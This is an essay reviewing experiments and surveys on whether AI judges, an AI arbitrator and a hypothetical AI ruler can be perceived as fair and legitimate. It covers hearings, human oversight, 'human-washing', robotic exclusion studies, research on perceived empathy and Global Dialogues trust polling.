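| AI judge | 4.08 | 4.30 |

An AI judge that listens to John scores 4.30, still lower than the 4.59 for a human judge who doesn't listen. The hearing closes a little under half of the gap between the AI judge and that human judge.

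A hearing also seems to add less before an AI (0.23 points) than before a human (0.36). Chen and colleagues found no reliable difference between these figures and concluded that people do not regard a hearing before a machine as meaningless. That seems right, since 0.23 points is clearly more than zero. But in both of their studies, the benefit was smaller before an AI than before a human. The average difference, with more weight given to the larger study, is about 0.17 points, and its margin of error only just includes zero.

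A hearing can do more in combination with an interpretable decision, which added 0.26 points for the AI. Each average in the table mixes interpretable and uninterpretable decisions in about equal numbers. An AI judge that offers both a hearing and an interpretable decision should therefore score about

4.30 + 0.13 = 4.43,

and a human judge who offers neither should score about

4.59 − 0.17 = 4.42.

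This assumes that the benefits of the two features simply add up. The ratings support it, since Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups. They call this "algorithmic offsetting," meaning that a better procedure makes up for the public's dislike of the decision-maker.

The comparison sets the best AI procedure against the worst human one, so it may look rigged. A human judge who offered a hearing and an easily understood decision would score about 5.12, almost 0.7 points more than the AI. Chen and colleagues reply that many human proceedings have no hearing and many human decisions are hard to follow, while an AI might be able to provide both at low cost. This reply would be even stronger for an AI ruler, which could consult more people than any legislature could. But people can vote for a legislature, and nothing in John Smith's story is equivalent to voting.

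Offsetting may also invite abuse because, as Chen and colleagues point out, people can exploit a decision rule they understand. If the ruler openly gave fuel tax rebates to people who lived far from work, some would register at a cousin's address in the country. The ruler could prevent this by keeping part of its reasoning secret, but would then lose some of the fairness that interpretability brings.

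### Respect or influence

We cannot tell from these experiments whether the hearing helped because it showed John respect or because it might have helped him win. He spoke before the decision, and the algorithm took account of what he said. Neither study tested postdecision voice. The control model and the relational model both predict what Chen and colleagues found.

Part of the benefit may come from the wording of the no-hearing condition, in which participants read that John did not get a hearing but that some people in his position do. They may have thought that he had missed out on something others received, a slight that would not arise under a ruler that gave nobody a hearing.

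A hearing before an AI can affect the result. Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, reported a test in which one AI prosecuted, another defended and a third judged, using evidence from real court cases in England and Wales, Ireland and the United States. Across 20 AI systems, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of cases on average. A control theorist should be pleased that the judge responds to argument, but John would have less reason to be pleased if the prosecutor could afford a better AI than he could. A ruler this easy to persuade would give more influence to citizens with better advocates.

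Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's hearings and explanations could be shams. Their participants had no way to detect this, because they had only the story as evidence that the algorithm listened and that its reasoning was open to inspection.

### Better decisions or better treatment

Chen and colleagues also tried to find out why people thought the AI was less fair. They asked participants in the bail study about four other beliefs, then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fairness gap each belief explained. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole gap, for instance, people who thought the human and the AI were equally accurate would rate them as equally fair.

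| Belief | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments | 2.0% |
| The judge understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| The judge considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| The judge usually decides correctly | 29.3% |

Beliefs about thoroughness and accuracy account for about 57 percent of the gap, and beliefs about voice and understanding for 14 percent. People seem to have rated the AI lower mainly because they expected it to make worse decisions, and much less because they thought it could not listen or understand. If so, an AI could close much of the gap by showing that it makes good decisions. That would help a competent ruler, but its legitimacy would then depend more on its results than on how respectfully it treated people.

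The low figure for voice means only that differences in perceived voice explain little of the difference in fairness ratings between human and AI judges. Voice can still matter, since a hearing raised the ratings for both.

These shares depend on strong assumptions. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned which kind of judge people read about, but they could not randomly assign what people believed about it. They therefore had to assume that, among people who read about the same kind of judge and had the same trust in legal authorities, nothing else influenced both the belief and the fairness rating. They say this cannot be verified. A general unease about computers would violate this assumption, because it could lower every rating. They also assumed that if a belief matters more for one kind of judge than for the other, the difference is the same for everybody.

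The order of the questions is another problem. Participants rated fairness first and the supposed reasons for it afterwards, so those who had just called the AI unfair may have lowered their estimates of its accuracy to match, even though they had read that the algorithm was very accurate.

Whether thoroughness belongs with good decisions is also debatable. Relational theorists treat an open and accurate view of the facts as part of neutrality, and a litigant may feel respected when a judge reads the whole file. If we count thoroughness as good treatment instead, treatment accounts for 41 percent of the gap and accuracy for 29 percent.

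Later work also casts doubt on the role of accuracy. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 people about predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees in towns. They too found that people rated fully automated decisions as the least fair, but perceived accuracy did not explain the low rating. John's supporters may have thought harder about mistakes because they knew he had lost, whereas participants in this study did not know how any particular case turned out.

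Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, avoided mediation analysis by telling participants how often each system made mistakes. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between pairs of hiring systems. The systems varied in who made the decision, whether applicants could appeal to a human, and whether 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants were wrongly rejected.

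Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent made applicants 28.5 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Having a human make the decision, with the AI screening applicants or giving advice, added about as much, 27.2 points. The human's advantage was smallest when mistakes were most common. It was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10 percent, 28.9 at 20 percent and 23.9 at 30 percent. If people wanted the human only to catch mistakes, the advantage should have been largest at the highest error rate. The right to appeal added 15.6 points, and its value did not rise with the error rate either.

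Wang and colleagues think this fits the idea that people value procedure partly for its own sake. They mention other explanations, including that applicants may doubt whether appeals work in a system that makes so many mistakes. A control theorist might instead argue that a rejected applicant wants the job whether or not the rejection was a mistake, and an appeal gives her another chance at it. That chance could be worth about as much to her under an accurate system as under an inaccurate one. The result therefore counts against the idea that people want procedures only to correct errors, but not against the idea that they want influence.

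Chen and colleagues predicted in 2022 that more accurate machines might eventually erode the fairness gap. On some legal tasks, AI is already more accurate than human judges. In an experiment reported in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5, now an older OpenAI model, had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. It chose the legally correct law every time, while human judges did so 52 percent of the time. Yet researchers still found a fairness gap in 2025 and 2026. Public opinion may lag behind the technology, or accuracy may be only part of what people miss in an AI judge.

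### A human with the final say

Adding a person to the procedure closes the fairness gap between human and AI judges more reliably than adding a hearing. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. In some versions, a human judge consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept final authority. This removed the gap even when the judge barely scrutinized the recommendation, which an earlier seminar summary of the project describes as a brief rather than a thorough review (Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics [ACLE], 2025).

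Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found much the same in an online experiment with 264 people. Participants evaluated a legal decision and were told different things about who had made it. They rated an AI judge as less fair than a human judge in both its procedure and its treatment of people, but rated a human working with an AI much like a human alone. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the last two.

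Accuracy alone can't easily explain the 2026 results. A judge who glances at a recommendation can catch an absurd mistake but probably not a subtle one, so a brief review should have closed only part of the gap. John's own control can't explain the results either, since he has no more power over a human judge than over an algorithm. Perhaps people think that only another person can recognize John as a person. They may also want someone answerable, and a human judge has superiors and a reputation to lose. If the second explanation is right, a ruler that answers to nobody would be harder to legitimate.

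The finding worried Chen and colleagues, who warn of "human-washing". If people respond to a human's presence but pay little attention to what the human does, an official's signature could make a flawed algorithm seem fair. Participants in the study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach were somewhat more discerning. They rated a machine's prediction with close human involvement as fairer than any other procedure, including a human deciding alone. But they did not distinguish between a human deciding alone and a human who usually just followed the machine.

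Adding a human closed the whole gap among White participants and conservatives, but only part of it among Black liberals. According to the ACLE summary, the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White participants to begin with. Distrust of human judges may explain both results, because people who distrust them may dislike AI judges less and find the addition of a human less reassuring. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study with a similar pattern, in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a traffic officer after seeing a picture suggesting that their city's police department had too few Black officers.

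Human oversight can be weak in practice. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers sometimes defer to the recommendations they should be checking, and sometimes make the results less accurate when they intervene. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examined the European Union's AI Act and concluded that overseeing high-risk systems in court is too large a task for judges alone. A litigant may have little recourse if the judge doesn't try to oversee the system. In August, a court held that a judge who had allegedly relied entirely on AI for an order was immune from suit, according to Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity, Court Rules* (2026).

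The benevolent AI ruler cannot use this remedy honestly, because by definition no human has authority over it. It could hire a person to sign its laws, but if she could refuse, the AI would no longer be sole ruler. If she could not, her signature would be human-washing. The 2026 experiments suggest that many people would not look closely enough to tell the difference, at least at first. They might begin to doubt that she could refuse after she had signed thousands of laws without rejecting any.

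### Judging a stranger's case

Nearly all of these participants judged what happened to somebody else. They read about John for a few minutes, and the algorithm's decision did not affect them. As Wang and colleagues note, people who are subject to a decision react differently from onlookers. An onlooker may notice a principle that a defendant is too worried about prison to care about. She may also overlook the humiliation of pleading with a machine, or the relief of not having to plead with a person.

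In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) brought participants closer to the experience of punishment with a public good game, like Gallier's with the common pot, in which a human or an algorithm could punish those who broke the rules. Participants thought human and algorithmic penalties about equally fair, except that they thought a less severe penalty fairer when a human judge had chosen it. Players who had seriously broken the rules preferred the algorithm when they did not know how severe the penalty would be.

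This is a much better result for an AI authority than that of the John Smith experiments, although a fine in a game is much less serious than a prison sentence. In the exception, the human could have been harsher but chose not to, which shows some goodwill. An AI ruler might reduce the same fine and get less credit for it, if people attributed the leniency to a software setting. The rule-breakers' preference for the algorithm is less of an endorsement, because they may have simply feared an angry human rather than trusted the algorithm to be impartial.

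The job seekers in the study by Wang and colleagues were at least choosing systems that would evaluate them, though only hypothetically. On five-point scales, they rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8 percent doubted its legitimacy but still intended to apply. So neither heavy use of an AI ruler's services nor full tax receipts would show that people consent to its rule.

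The clearest evidence on legitimacy comes from *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, a nationally representative survey of 2,246 Kenyans. Kenya's courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases, and its judicial authorities have said they are open to new technology. The survey described four short cases in which a court relied on legal research by either a person or a computer program. In one, a man rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, despite a rule that bans such taxis there to protect shoppers. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the court's decision was legitimate. The average was 3.49 when a program had done the research and 3.51 when a person had. A statistical comparison favored "no difference" over "some difference" by about 25 to 1.

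The Kenyans cared more about how the court read the rule. They rated decisions that followed its purpose at 3.59 and decisions that followed its wording at 3.40, though they preferred the wording-based decisions in two of the four cases, including the one about the mall. Accuracy may therefore not be enough to win people over, because a machine that always applies the letter of the law could be perfectly accurate by a lawyer's standard and still decide some cases in a way the public thinks wrong.

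But the program in Kenya only advised the court. Even in the stories where an algorithm ruled alone, it was one judge within a system that humans had set up and could change. A participant who thought the algorithm had treated John badly could assume that a higher court might reverse its decision or that legislators might abolish it. If an AI controlled the whole system, the fairness gap might be much larger than 0.5 points, and a hearing might do less to close it.

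The American Arbitration Association already offers something like John's hearing in real disputes. According to its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the AI summarizes each party's submissions, asks the parties to confirm the summaries, and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and issues the award. *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* explains that the AI asks the parties "Did I get it right?" and that the human arbitrator can see their answers. The association hopes people will accept results more readily if they feel understood, though whether a machine can make them feel that way is a separate question.

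This is a fuller hearing than the one in the 2020 story, where John spoke to a computer that only took down his words. Researchers could run a good field test by comparing the losing parties' views with those of people who lost before a human alone, but they would have to allow for who takes part. Gowling WLG, a law firm, notes that the scheme covers only construction disputes that the arbitrator can decide on documents, and that both sides must opt in. A builder who dislikes being judged by an AI can insist on a human arbitrator, whereas the woman with the long drive would have to take her complaint about the fuel tax to the AI.

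## Whether a machine can tell people that they belong

According to the relational model, a judge's courtesy matters because of whom the judge speaks for. When a court listens patiently to a woman, she learns something about how her society regards her. A stranger on a train could listen just as patiently, but it would not affect her standing. The model therefore assumes that the authority represents a group the person cares about. Courts, employers and legislatures clearly act for somebody, but it is less clear whom an AI ruler would act for. If people decided that it acted for nobody, its courtesy might do no more for their standing than the stranger's would.

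### Courtesy from insiders and outsiders

Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) tested this assumption in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*. They mailed a survey about a conflict with a supervisor to members of four ethnically based unions at a public-sector organization. They analyzed the 221 replies in which the supervisor came from a different ethnic group, because an employee could see such a conflict as either between colleagues or between groups. They also asked how strongly employees identified with the organization and with their own ethnic group. The last two columns of the table show how strongly treatment and outcome predicted whether employees accepted the supervisor's decision.

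| Type of employee | Identifies with the organization | Identifies with ethnic group | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Assimilators" (35 people) | Strongly | Weakly | .50 | .24 |
| "Biculturalists" (73) | Strongly | Strongly | .55 | .27 |
| "Separatists" (62) | Weakly | Strongly | .11 | .71 |

Suppose a supervisor treats an employee one standard deviation better than average but gives her a result one standard deviation worse. These weights predict that her acceptance will be 0.26 standard deviations above average if she is an assimilator, 0.28 above if she is a biculturalist, and 0.60 below if she is a separatist. Respect made up for a bad result only among people who felt attached to the organization, whether or not they were also loyal to an ethnic group.

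The groups were small, and a survey cannot show whether fair treatment or identification with the group came first. Huo and colleagues point out that fair treatment may lead people to identify with the group. That would help an AI ruler, since citizens who began as separatists might come to identify with the wider society after some years of decent treatment. The researchers also left out employees who identified weakly with both groups, because the theory makes no prediction about people who attach little value to membership, but a ruler would have to govern those people too.

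Experiments give firmer evidence that the authority's group matters. In *The Self-Relevant Implications of the Group-Value Model*, Smith, Tyler and colleagues (1998) gave 117 Berkeley students a test of social skill. The grader appeared in a video wearing a sweatshirt from either Berkeley or Stanford, its rival. She either marked each student's answers carefully and offered to discuss them, or said she had no time and glanced at the first page. The students then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much others respected and admired them. With the Berkeley grader, careful treatment raised this rating from 4.64 to 5.36. With the Stanford grader, it was 4.96 after careless treatment and 4.70 after careful treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

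In a second experiment, a supervisor from one of the two universities sent students polite or rude e-mails about their work. Among students who got poor results, those with a Berkeley supervisor felt more respected when the e-mails were polite (5.85) than when they were rude (5.25), but those with a Stanford supervisor felt less respected when the e-mails were polite (5.41) than when they were rude (6.30). Smith and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that people can dismiss an outsider's rudeness as prejudice, and that a rival's sweatshirt may remind people of their own group, whose opinion they value more.

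The supervisor was fictional, and the researchers had written his e-mails in advance. They dropped eight students who asked him direct questions, such as "Are you a real human being?", because he could not answer. The remaining students were responding to an automated authority, and its courtesy made some of them feel respected. A machine's words can evidently convey standing when people believe that a member of their own group wrote them, but an honest AI ruler could not rely on that belief.

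### Three ways to speak for a group

A machine might meet the model's assumption by being a member of the group, representing a human group, or influencing how people treat one another.

An AI would count as a member only if people thought of it as one of them, which may be easier to achieve than it sounds. *Excluded by Robots* (Erel, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a card game experiment by Häring and colleagues that presented one robot as a member of the player's own group and another as an outsider. Players reacted more warmly to the robot from their own group and cooperated with it more readily. But citizens share much more than players on the same side in a card game do. They share a tax system, roads and hospitals, while an AI ruler would never pay fuel tax or wait for a doctor. It could also presumably expel other members, who would have no power to expel it.

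An AI ruler could represent a group without resembling its members. The supervisors in the 1996 survey differed in ethnicity from the employees, yet their courtesy mattered to anyone who identified with the organization. Huo and colleagues (2005) report the same pattern in a survey about the police and other legal authorities, where people gave more weight to how an officer of another ethnicity treated them if they identified strongly with a wider group that included them both. An AI ruler's subjects would still need to care about the group it acted for and take its conduct as a sign of what that group thought of them.

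It is harder to say whether a ruler nobody can remove could meet the second condition. Huo and colleagues (1996) write of "the group that empowers the authority," which seems to require that the group gave the authority its power, but not that the group can take it back. Some evidence supports this weaker requirement. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people who thought the United States Supreme Court treated people fairly also felt more respected by other members of their society, even though voters cannot remove the justices. But elected politicians appoint the justices, Congress can impeach them, and each one eventually retires or dies, so the public has some indirect control over the Court that it would not have over the AI ruler.

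That hold may be what makes an authority's manners informative. Suppose the woman with the long drive is 60 percent sure that her fellow citizens respect people like her. An official who wants to keep his job might be polite to her 90 percent of the time if they do respect such people, but only 50 percent of the time if they don't, because rudeness toward an unpopular group costs few votes. If he is polite, she should become

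0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 73 percent

sure. The AI ruler would be polite to her whatever the other citizens thought, so its politeness should leave her at 60 percent. The numbers are invented, but the point does not depend on them. An authority that treats everyone well regardless of public opinion cannot, by doing so, reveal what the public thinks of anyone.

A defender could answer that the ruler's courtesy reflects an earlier decision by the citizens. If they had set up the ruler and instructed it to treat everyone as an equal, its courtesy would remind a citizen of what they had agreed, much as a constitution does. I find this persuasive for the first generation. The argument weakens as the people who made the agreement die or change their minds, because the ruler would stay polite either way. It doesn't apply if a company installed the ruler without asking anyone. But people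 may not reason this carefully, and might go on feeling recognized out of habit.

The third route avoids the problem because other citizens would convey standing. The ruler would only have to get them to treat one another well, perhaps by setting up juries and local assemblies or by helping people express themselves. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomized trial in which AI suggested wording to people who were answering someone in distress. The suggestions made their replies more empathic, especially among those who had struggled at first. A machine's influence on how people treat one another can also do harm. Erel and colleagues describe a study in which a robotic arm handed out blocks to two people building a tower together. When it gave one of them more than the other, the pair built shorter towers and were less satisfied with their teamwork.

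This route has drawbacks for the ruler. Kindness prompted by a machine may seem less kind to people who know about the prompting. The ruler also might get no credit. If the woman feels respected because her neighbors treat her well, that gives her a reason to value her neighbors, but not obviously to obey the AI. Finally, people in the Indonesian villages courted their neighbors because each neighbor had a vote, and the ruler would have abolished that incentive.

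### Left out by a computer

There is a good deal of evidence that machines can make people feel they don't belong, but it is less certain that they can make people feel they belong. Perhaps machines can take standing away more easily than they can give it. If so, an AI ruler could lose much by being rude but gain little by being courteous. The relational model on its own does not predict this asymmetry, because it implies that a machine people see as their representative can both raise and lower their standing, and that a machine they see as an outsider can do neither.

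The evidence on exclusion comes mainly from Cyberball, a computer game in which a participant tosses a ball with two other players. The program controls both of them, though participants usually think they are people elsewhere. Included participants get an equal share of the throws, while excluded ones get the ball once or twice at the start and then watch the others play. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis of 120 Cyberball studies, estimates that more than 19,500 people have played the game. Exclusion typically lowers participants' mood and their ratings of belonging, self-esteem, control and meaningful existence.

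Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, expected the effect to disappear if people knew that no human was excluding them. In their first study, they convinced some participants that they were playing against a computer, and exclusion lowered all four ratings about as much as it did for participants who believed the other players were human. In the second, they also told some participants that the players, whether human or computer, were following a script. Exclusion was about as unpleasant for these participants, even though nobody had decided to exclude them.

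Erel and colleagues built a physical version of the game with two robots, one like a desk lamp and the other a small ball that rolled on a dome. A hidden magnet moved the game's ball around a table. Participants received 4, 13 or 29 of the 39 throws, with twelve people in each group. Those who received only 4 reported less belonging, control and meaningful existence than the others. Eleven of those twelve described feeling excluded, and one wondered what she had done wrong. Several were surprised by how much the machines' behavior bothered them.

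Self-esteem followed a different pattern. Being left out did not reliably lower it below that of people who got a fair share of the throws, but getting three-quarters of the throws raised it. This counts against the idea that machines can only make people feel worse about themselves. One participant who got a fair share reported arriving "as a stranger" and said that the robots "let me feel part of the group."

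The belonging ratings don't settle the matter either, because no group rated its belonging without playing. Excluded players scored below included ones, but exclusion may have lowered belonging, inclusion may have raised it, or both. Researchers describe the difference as harm because they treat a fair share as normal. To test whether exclusion and inclusion have unequal effects, they would need to know how people feel when they have had no contact with the machines.

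In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked people about fictional cases in which an algorithm had, for example, refused someone a loan or frozen a bank account. Among their complaints were indignity, arbitrariness and the use of generalizations about other people to judge an individual. People seem to apply much the same standards of justice to algorithms as to human officials, and can feel insulted by one. Since every case ended badly for the person concerned, the study could not show whether an algorithm can also make people feel dignified.

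### Whether exclusion says anything about the group

A simpler explanation for the ball-tossing results is that people react to being left out before they consider who is doing it, much as a loud noise startles someone who knows it is harmless. Zadro and colleagues concluded that people have a "very primitive and automatic" sensitivity to the slightest hint of exclusion. If the reaction is this automatic, it is no evidence of whether people regard the computer as part of a group, or as speaking for one.

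Later findings support this reading. *Facing ostracism* cites experiments in which exclusion still hurt participants when receiving the ball cost them money, and when they believed the players excluding them belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. Few participants would have wanted the Klan's approval. If exclusion still hurt them, exclusion by a machine can also hurt people without affecting their standing in any group they value.

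People can react to exclusion even when they only watch it. In the first of three studies in *How low can you still go?* (Pagliaro, Teresi and Ballone, 2025), 140 people watched a ball-tossing game. They felt worse when the human players excluded a robot than when they included it, and thought worse of those players. In the second study, 172 people reacted about the same whether the excluded player was a robot or a human. The third, with 238 people, moved the exclusion to social media and found that it made no difference how humanlike the robot was. Pagliaro and colleagues take this as evidence that people have a system for detecting exclusion that responds even when a robot is the one excluded.

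Observers of the exclusion also saw the humans and the robot as less of a group, which fits less neatly with an automatic reaction. This suggests that they could think of a robot as belonging to a group with humans, and people would have to think of an AI ruler that way for it to count as a member. But observers can react automatically to exclusion and also notice who belongs to a group.

The automatic reading also resolves an apparent contradiction with the Berkeley experiments, where a rude outsider did not make students feel less respected. Cyberball players rate how accepted they feel just after the game, while Smith and colleagues asked the Berkeley students whether people respected them in general. A computer's snub might hurt a person's feelings for a while without changing her view of what her community thinks of her, and in the relational model standing depends on that view.

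A direct test would need to measure both how people feel and how respected they think they are. In one experiment that nobody seems to have run, an AI that speaks for participants' own university would treat some of them kindly and others dismissively, while a third group had no contact with it. Researchers would then ask participants how they felt and, separately, how much they thought other members of the university respected them. If kindness and dismissal both changed how respected participants thought they were, the AI would have conveyed standing. If only dismissal did, the asymmetry between the two would be real. If neither did, and people merely felt better or worse, the automatic reading would be right.

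The last two cases have much the same practical consequences for an AI ruler. A dismissive ruler would hurt people whether or not they thought it represented them, and it would probably hurt the woman with the long drive even if she knew that it sent everyone the same curt bill. So a ruler would have good reason not to snub anyone. But if it succeeded, that would not show that people felt recognized.

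### Feeling heard by a machine

Research on empathy comes closer to testing whether a machine can make people feel that they belong. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had participants describe a difficult situation, then sent each of them a reply from an AI or a person and told them, truthfully or not, which it was. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. According to a USC (2024) news release, the two effects roughly canceled out.

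Even with the penalty for being labelled an AI, a ruler that admitted to being one would make people feel about as heard as an untrained human stranger who wrote back to them, and few governments reply to everybody. The penalty was smaller among people with a positive attitude to AI, so it could shrink as people get used to the technology.

But the AI label seems to weaken expressions of shared feeling and care the most, and these matter most to the relational model. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about her, rather than understanding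 her situation. People may accept that a machine understands them but still doubt that it has the goodwill that makes an authority seem trustworthy.

Better models do not seem to remove the doubt. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated one of the studies with a newer model and 272 participants. Participants rated the replies' empathy at about 9.2 out of 10 if they thought a person had written them and 8.5 if they thought an AI had. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original, but with so few participants the increase could be due to chance. As in the original, the gap was larger for shared feeling and care than for understanding. Both groups read replies from the same source, so improving the text cannot by itself close the gap.

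Rubin and colleagues also found that people who suspected an AI had helped a human write a reply thought the reply was less empathic. This is the first drawback of the third route, because neighbors may seem to care less if their kind words came from the ruler's suggestions. Zhao did not find a reliable effect like this, and wondered whether people are becoming more tolerant of such help.

Human backing does not necessarily make an AI's words seem more caring. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants read advice that researchers attributed to a human, an AI or both. Advice attributed to both seemed no more empathic than the AI's alone, and clearly less empathic than a human's. In the courtroom experiments, by contrast, giving a human judge the final say closed the human-AI fairness gap. People may want a human to take responsibility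 for a decision, and a brief review can seem to provide that. But for advice to seem empathic, they may need to believe that the words came from someone who cared.

### Preferring the human and rating the machine higher

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies that let participants choose between human and AI replies, whereas research participants are usually just given one. In the first three, participants imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, then picked a reply from one of two decks, truthfully labeled "human" and "AI". In the fourth, they described events from their own lives and said whether they wanted a reply from a human or an AI. Participants chose the human between 57 and 62 percent of the time. Yet in every study they rated the AI's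 replies as more empathic than the human ones, and the AI's replies made them feel more heard.

The AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. In the second study, where undergraduate research assistants wrote them, the AI was ahead by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale of feeling heard. In the third, where the writers were crisis responders and others whose writing had impressed earlier raters, the lead fell to 0.21. Participants also chose for themselves whether to get the AI's reply, so those who picked it may have been inclined to like it. But in Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht's *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), 556 participants compared replies to other people's experiences and also favored the AI, finding its replies more compassionate than those of trained responders even when they knew which replies were the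 AI's.

These results are consistent with the penalty that Rubin and colleagues found, because Rubin's team changed only the label on the text, while Wenger and colleagues let the text differ as well. Together, the findings imply that an AI's message loses something for coming from an AI but more than makes up for it by being better written. This is evidence against a strong version of the asymmetry, in which nothing kind a machine says can have any effect.

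Feeling heard is not the same as learning that one belongs. Wenger and colleagues measured feeling heard by asking whether a reply made people feel comforted, cared for and validated. When they asked whether people felt connected to whoever had replied, and whether the reply seemed authentic, the AI had no reliable lead over good human writers. These questions seem closer to standing, but they concern a bond with one correspondent rather than a place in a community. Each human reply came from a single anonymous person, who represented a community no more than the AI did.

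People may prefer a human because human attention is scarce. Someone who spends ten minutes on a stranger's troubles has given up ten minutes, so the stranger can infer that she matters at least that much. Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, but in the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.09 more points of feeling heard for human replies and only 0.72 for the AI's. An AI ruler could easily write a long letter to every citizen, so the letter would be weak evidence that any one of them mattered. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants in Rubin's research were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot could have answered at once.

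It would also be inconsistent to dismiss the pain of being excluded by a computer as a reflex but accept the comfort of its kind words as recognition, since people who react automatically to being left out may react just as automatically to kindness. Both reactions are real, and a ruler could keep its subjects in better spirits by attending to them, but neither shows that people regard the machine as speaking for their society.

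Comfort might grow into something more over time, but the longest relevant test lasted only five days. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 participants spent five consecutive days chatting with a friendly AI and another period keeping a journal. After the chats, they thought technology was much better at understanding their feelings and needs (67.8 against 51.6). Their trust in chatbots hardly differed (3.30 against 3.25), and the statistics favored no effect. An AI would rule for far longer than five days, but if the pattern lasted, people could come to feel that it understood them well and still not trust it with their affairs.

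## Trusting AI to be fair without letting it decide

In the courtroom and empathy experiments, people reacted to a particular decision or message. Surveys can measure more broadly whether people want AI to make public decisions at all. The most relevant series is the Global Dialogues, which the Collective Intelligence Project has held every few months since 2025. Press coverage of the series has contrasted two findings, that most people trust chatbots more than politicians and that only 3.7 percent would let an AI decide. Trusting an AI does differ from wanting it in charge, but these two figures make the difference look larger than it is.

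About a thousand people take part in each round. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page, the organizers recruit them through Prolific, a company that supplies research participants, for online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Participants answer set questions and vote on one another's ideas. The project's 2025 index, *How the World Lives with AI*, describes the sample as globally representative. But in its account of the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, the project cautions that this is not a nationally representative poll and that participants are mostly young (67 percent were under 35), urban and used to being online. Such people probably like AI more than average, so their trust in it may not be typical, but their refusals are stronger evidence than those of a typical sample would be.

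### The questions behind the numbers

The best-known result is that 58 percent trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, an account of the fourth round, gives two separate ratings rather than a direct choice between them. It reports that 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28 percent trusted elected officials to. The share who trusted the chatbot but not the officials could therefore be anywhere from 30 percent, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted the chatbot, to 58 percent, if nobody trusted both.

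The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, gives the same 58 percent figure for agreement with a different claim, that AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. The organization's other reports put agreement with almost the same statement at 37 or 38 percent, so the 58 percent looks like a mistake, unless adding the word "local" raised agreement by about 20 points.

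| Survey | Trust AI chatbots | Think AI could decide better than representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Round 4 (May 2025) | 58% | 38% |
| Rounds 3, 4 and 6 combined (March to August 2025) | 50% | 38% |
| 2025 index | 55% | 37% |
| Round 9 | not reported | 36.6% |

The combined figures come from the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*. If 58 percent is right for the fourth round, trust in the other two rounds must have averaged about 46 percent. That is a large swing within a few months, so the organization may have counted the answers differently. Belief that AI could make better decisions has been steadier. The organization's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that this belief rose slightly with each round in 2025, but it was no higher in the ninth round. It has always been a minority view.

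According to CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media*, almost 40 percent of respondents thought an AI would weigh their interests more fairly than a person in a decision affecting daily life, while about 31 percent thought a person would. This seems to contradict the courtroom experiments, in which people rated AI judges as less fair than human ones. Perhaps the results differ because the experiments described a competent human judge, while survey respondents asked only about "a person" may have imagined an official who once kept them waiting.

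In the ninth round, the organizers asked participants how they would most like community decisions to be handled. Nearly half (49.7 percent) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, 8.4 percent chose a human who decides for them, and 3.7 percent chose an AI that decides for them. The other 38 percent or so gave some other answer. CleanTechnica also reported that only 3.7 percent were willing to let AI make the actual choice, but the question asked which option people most wanted, not which ones they would accept.

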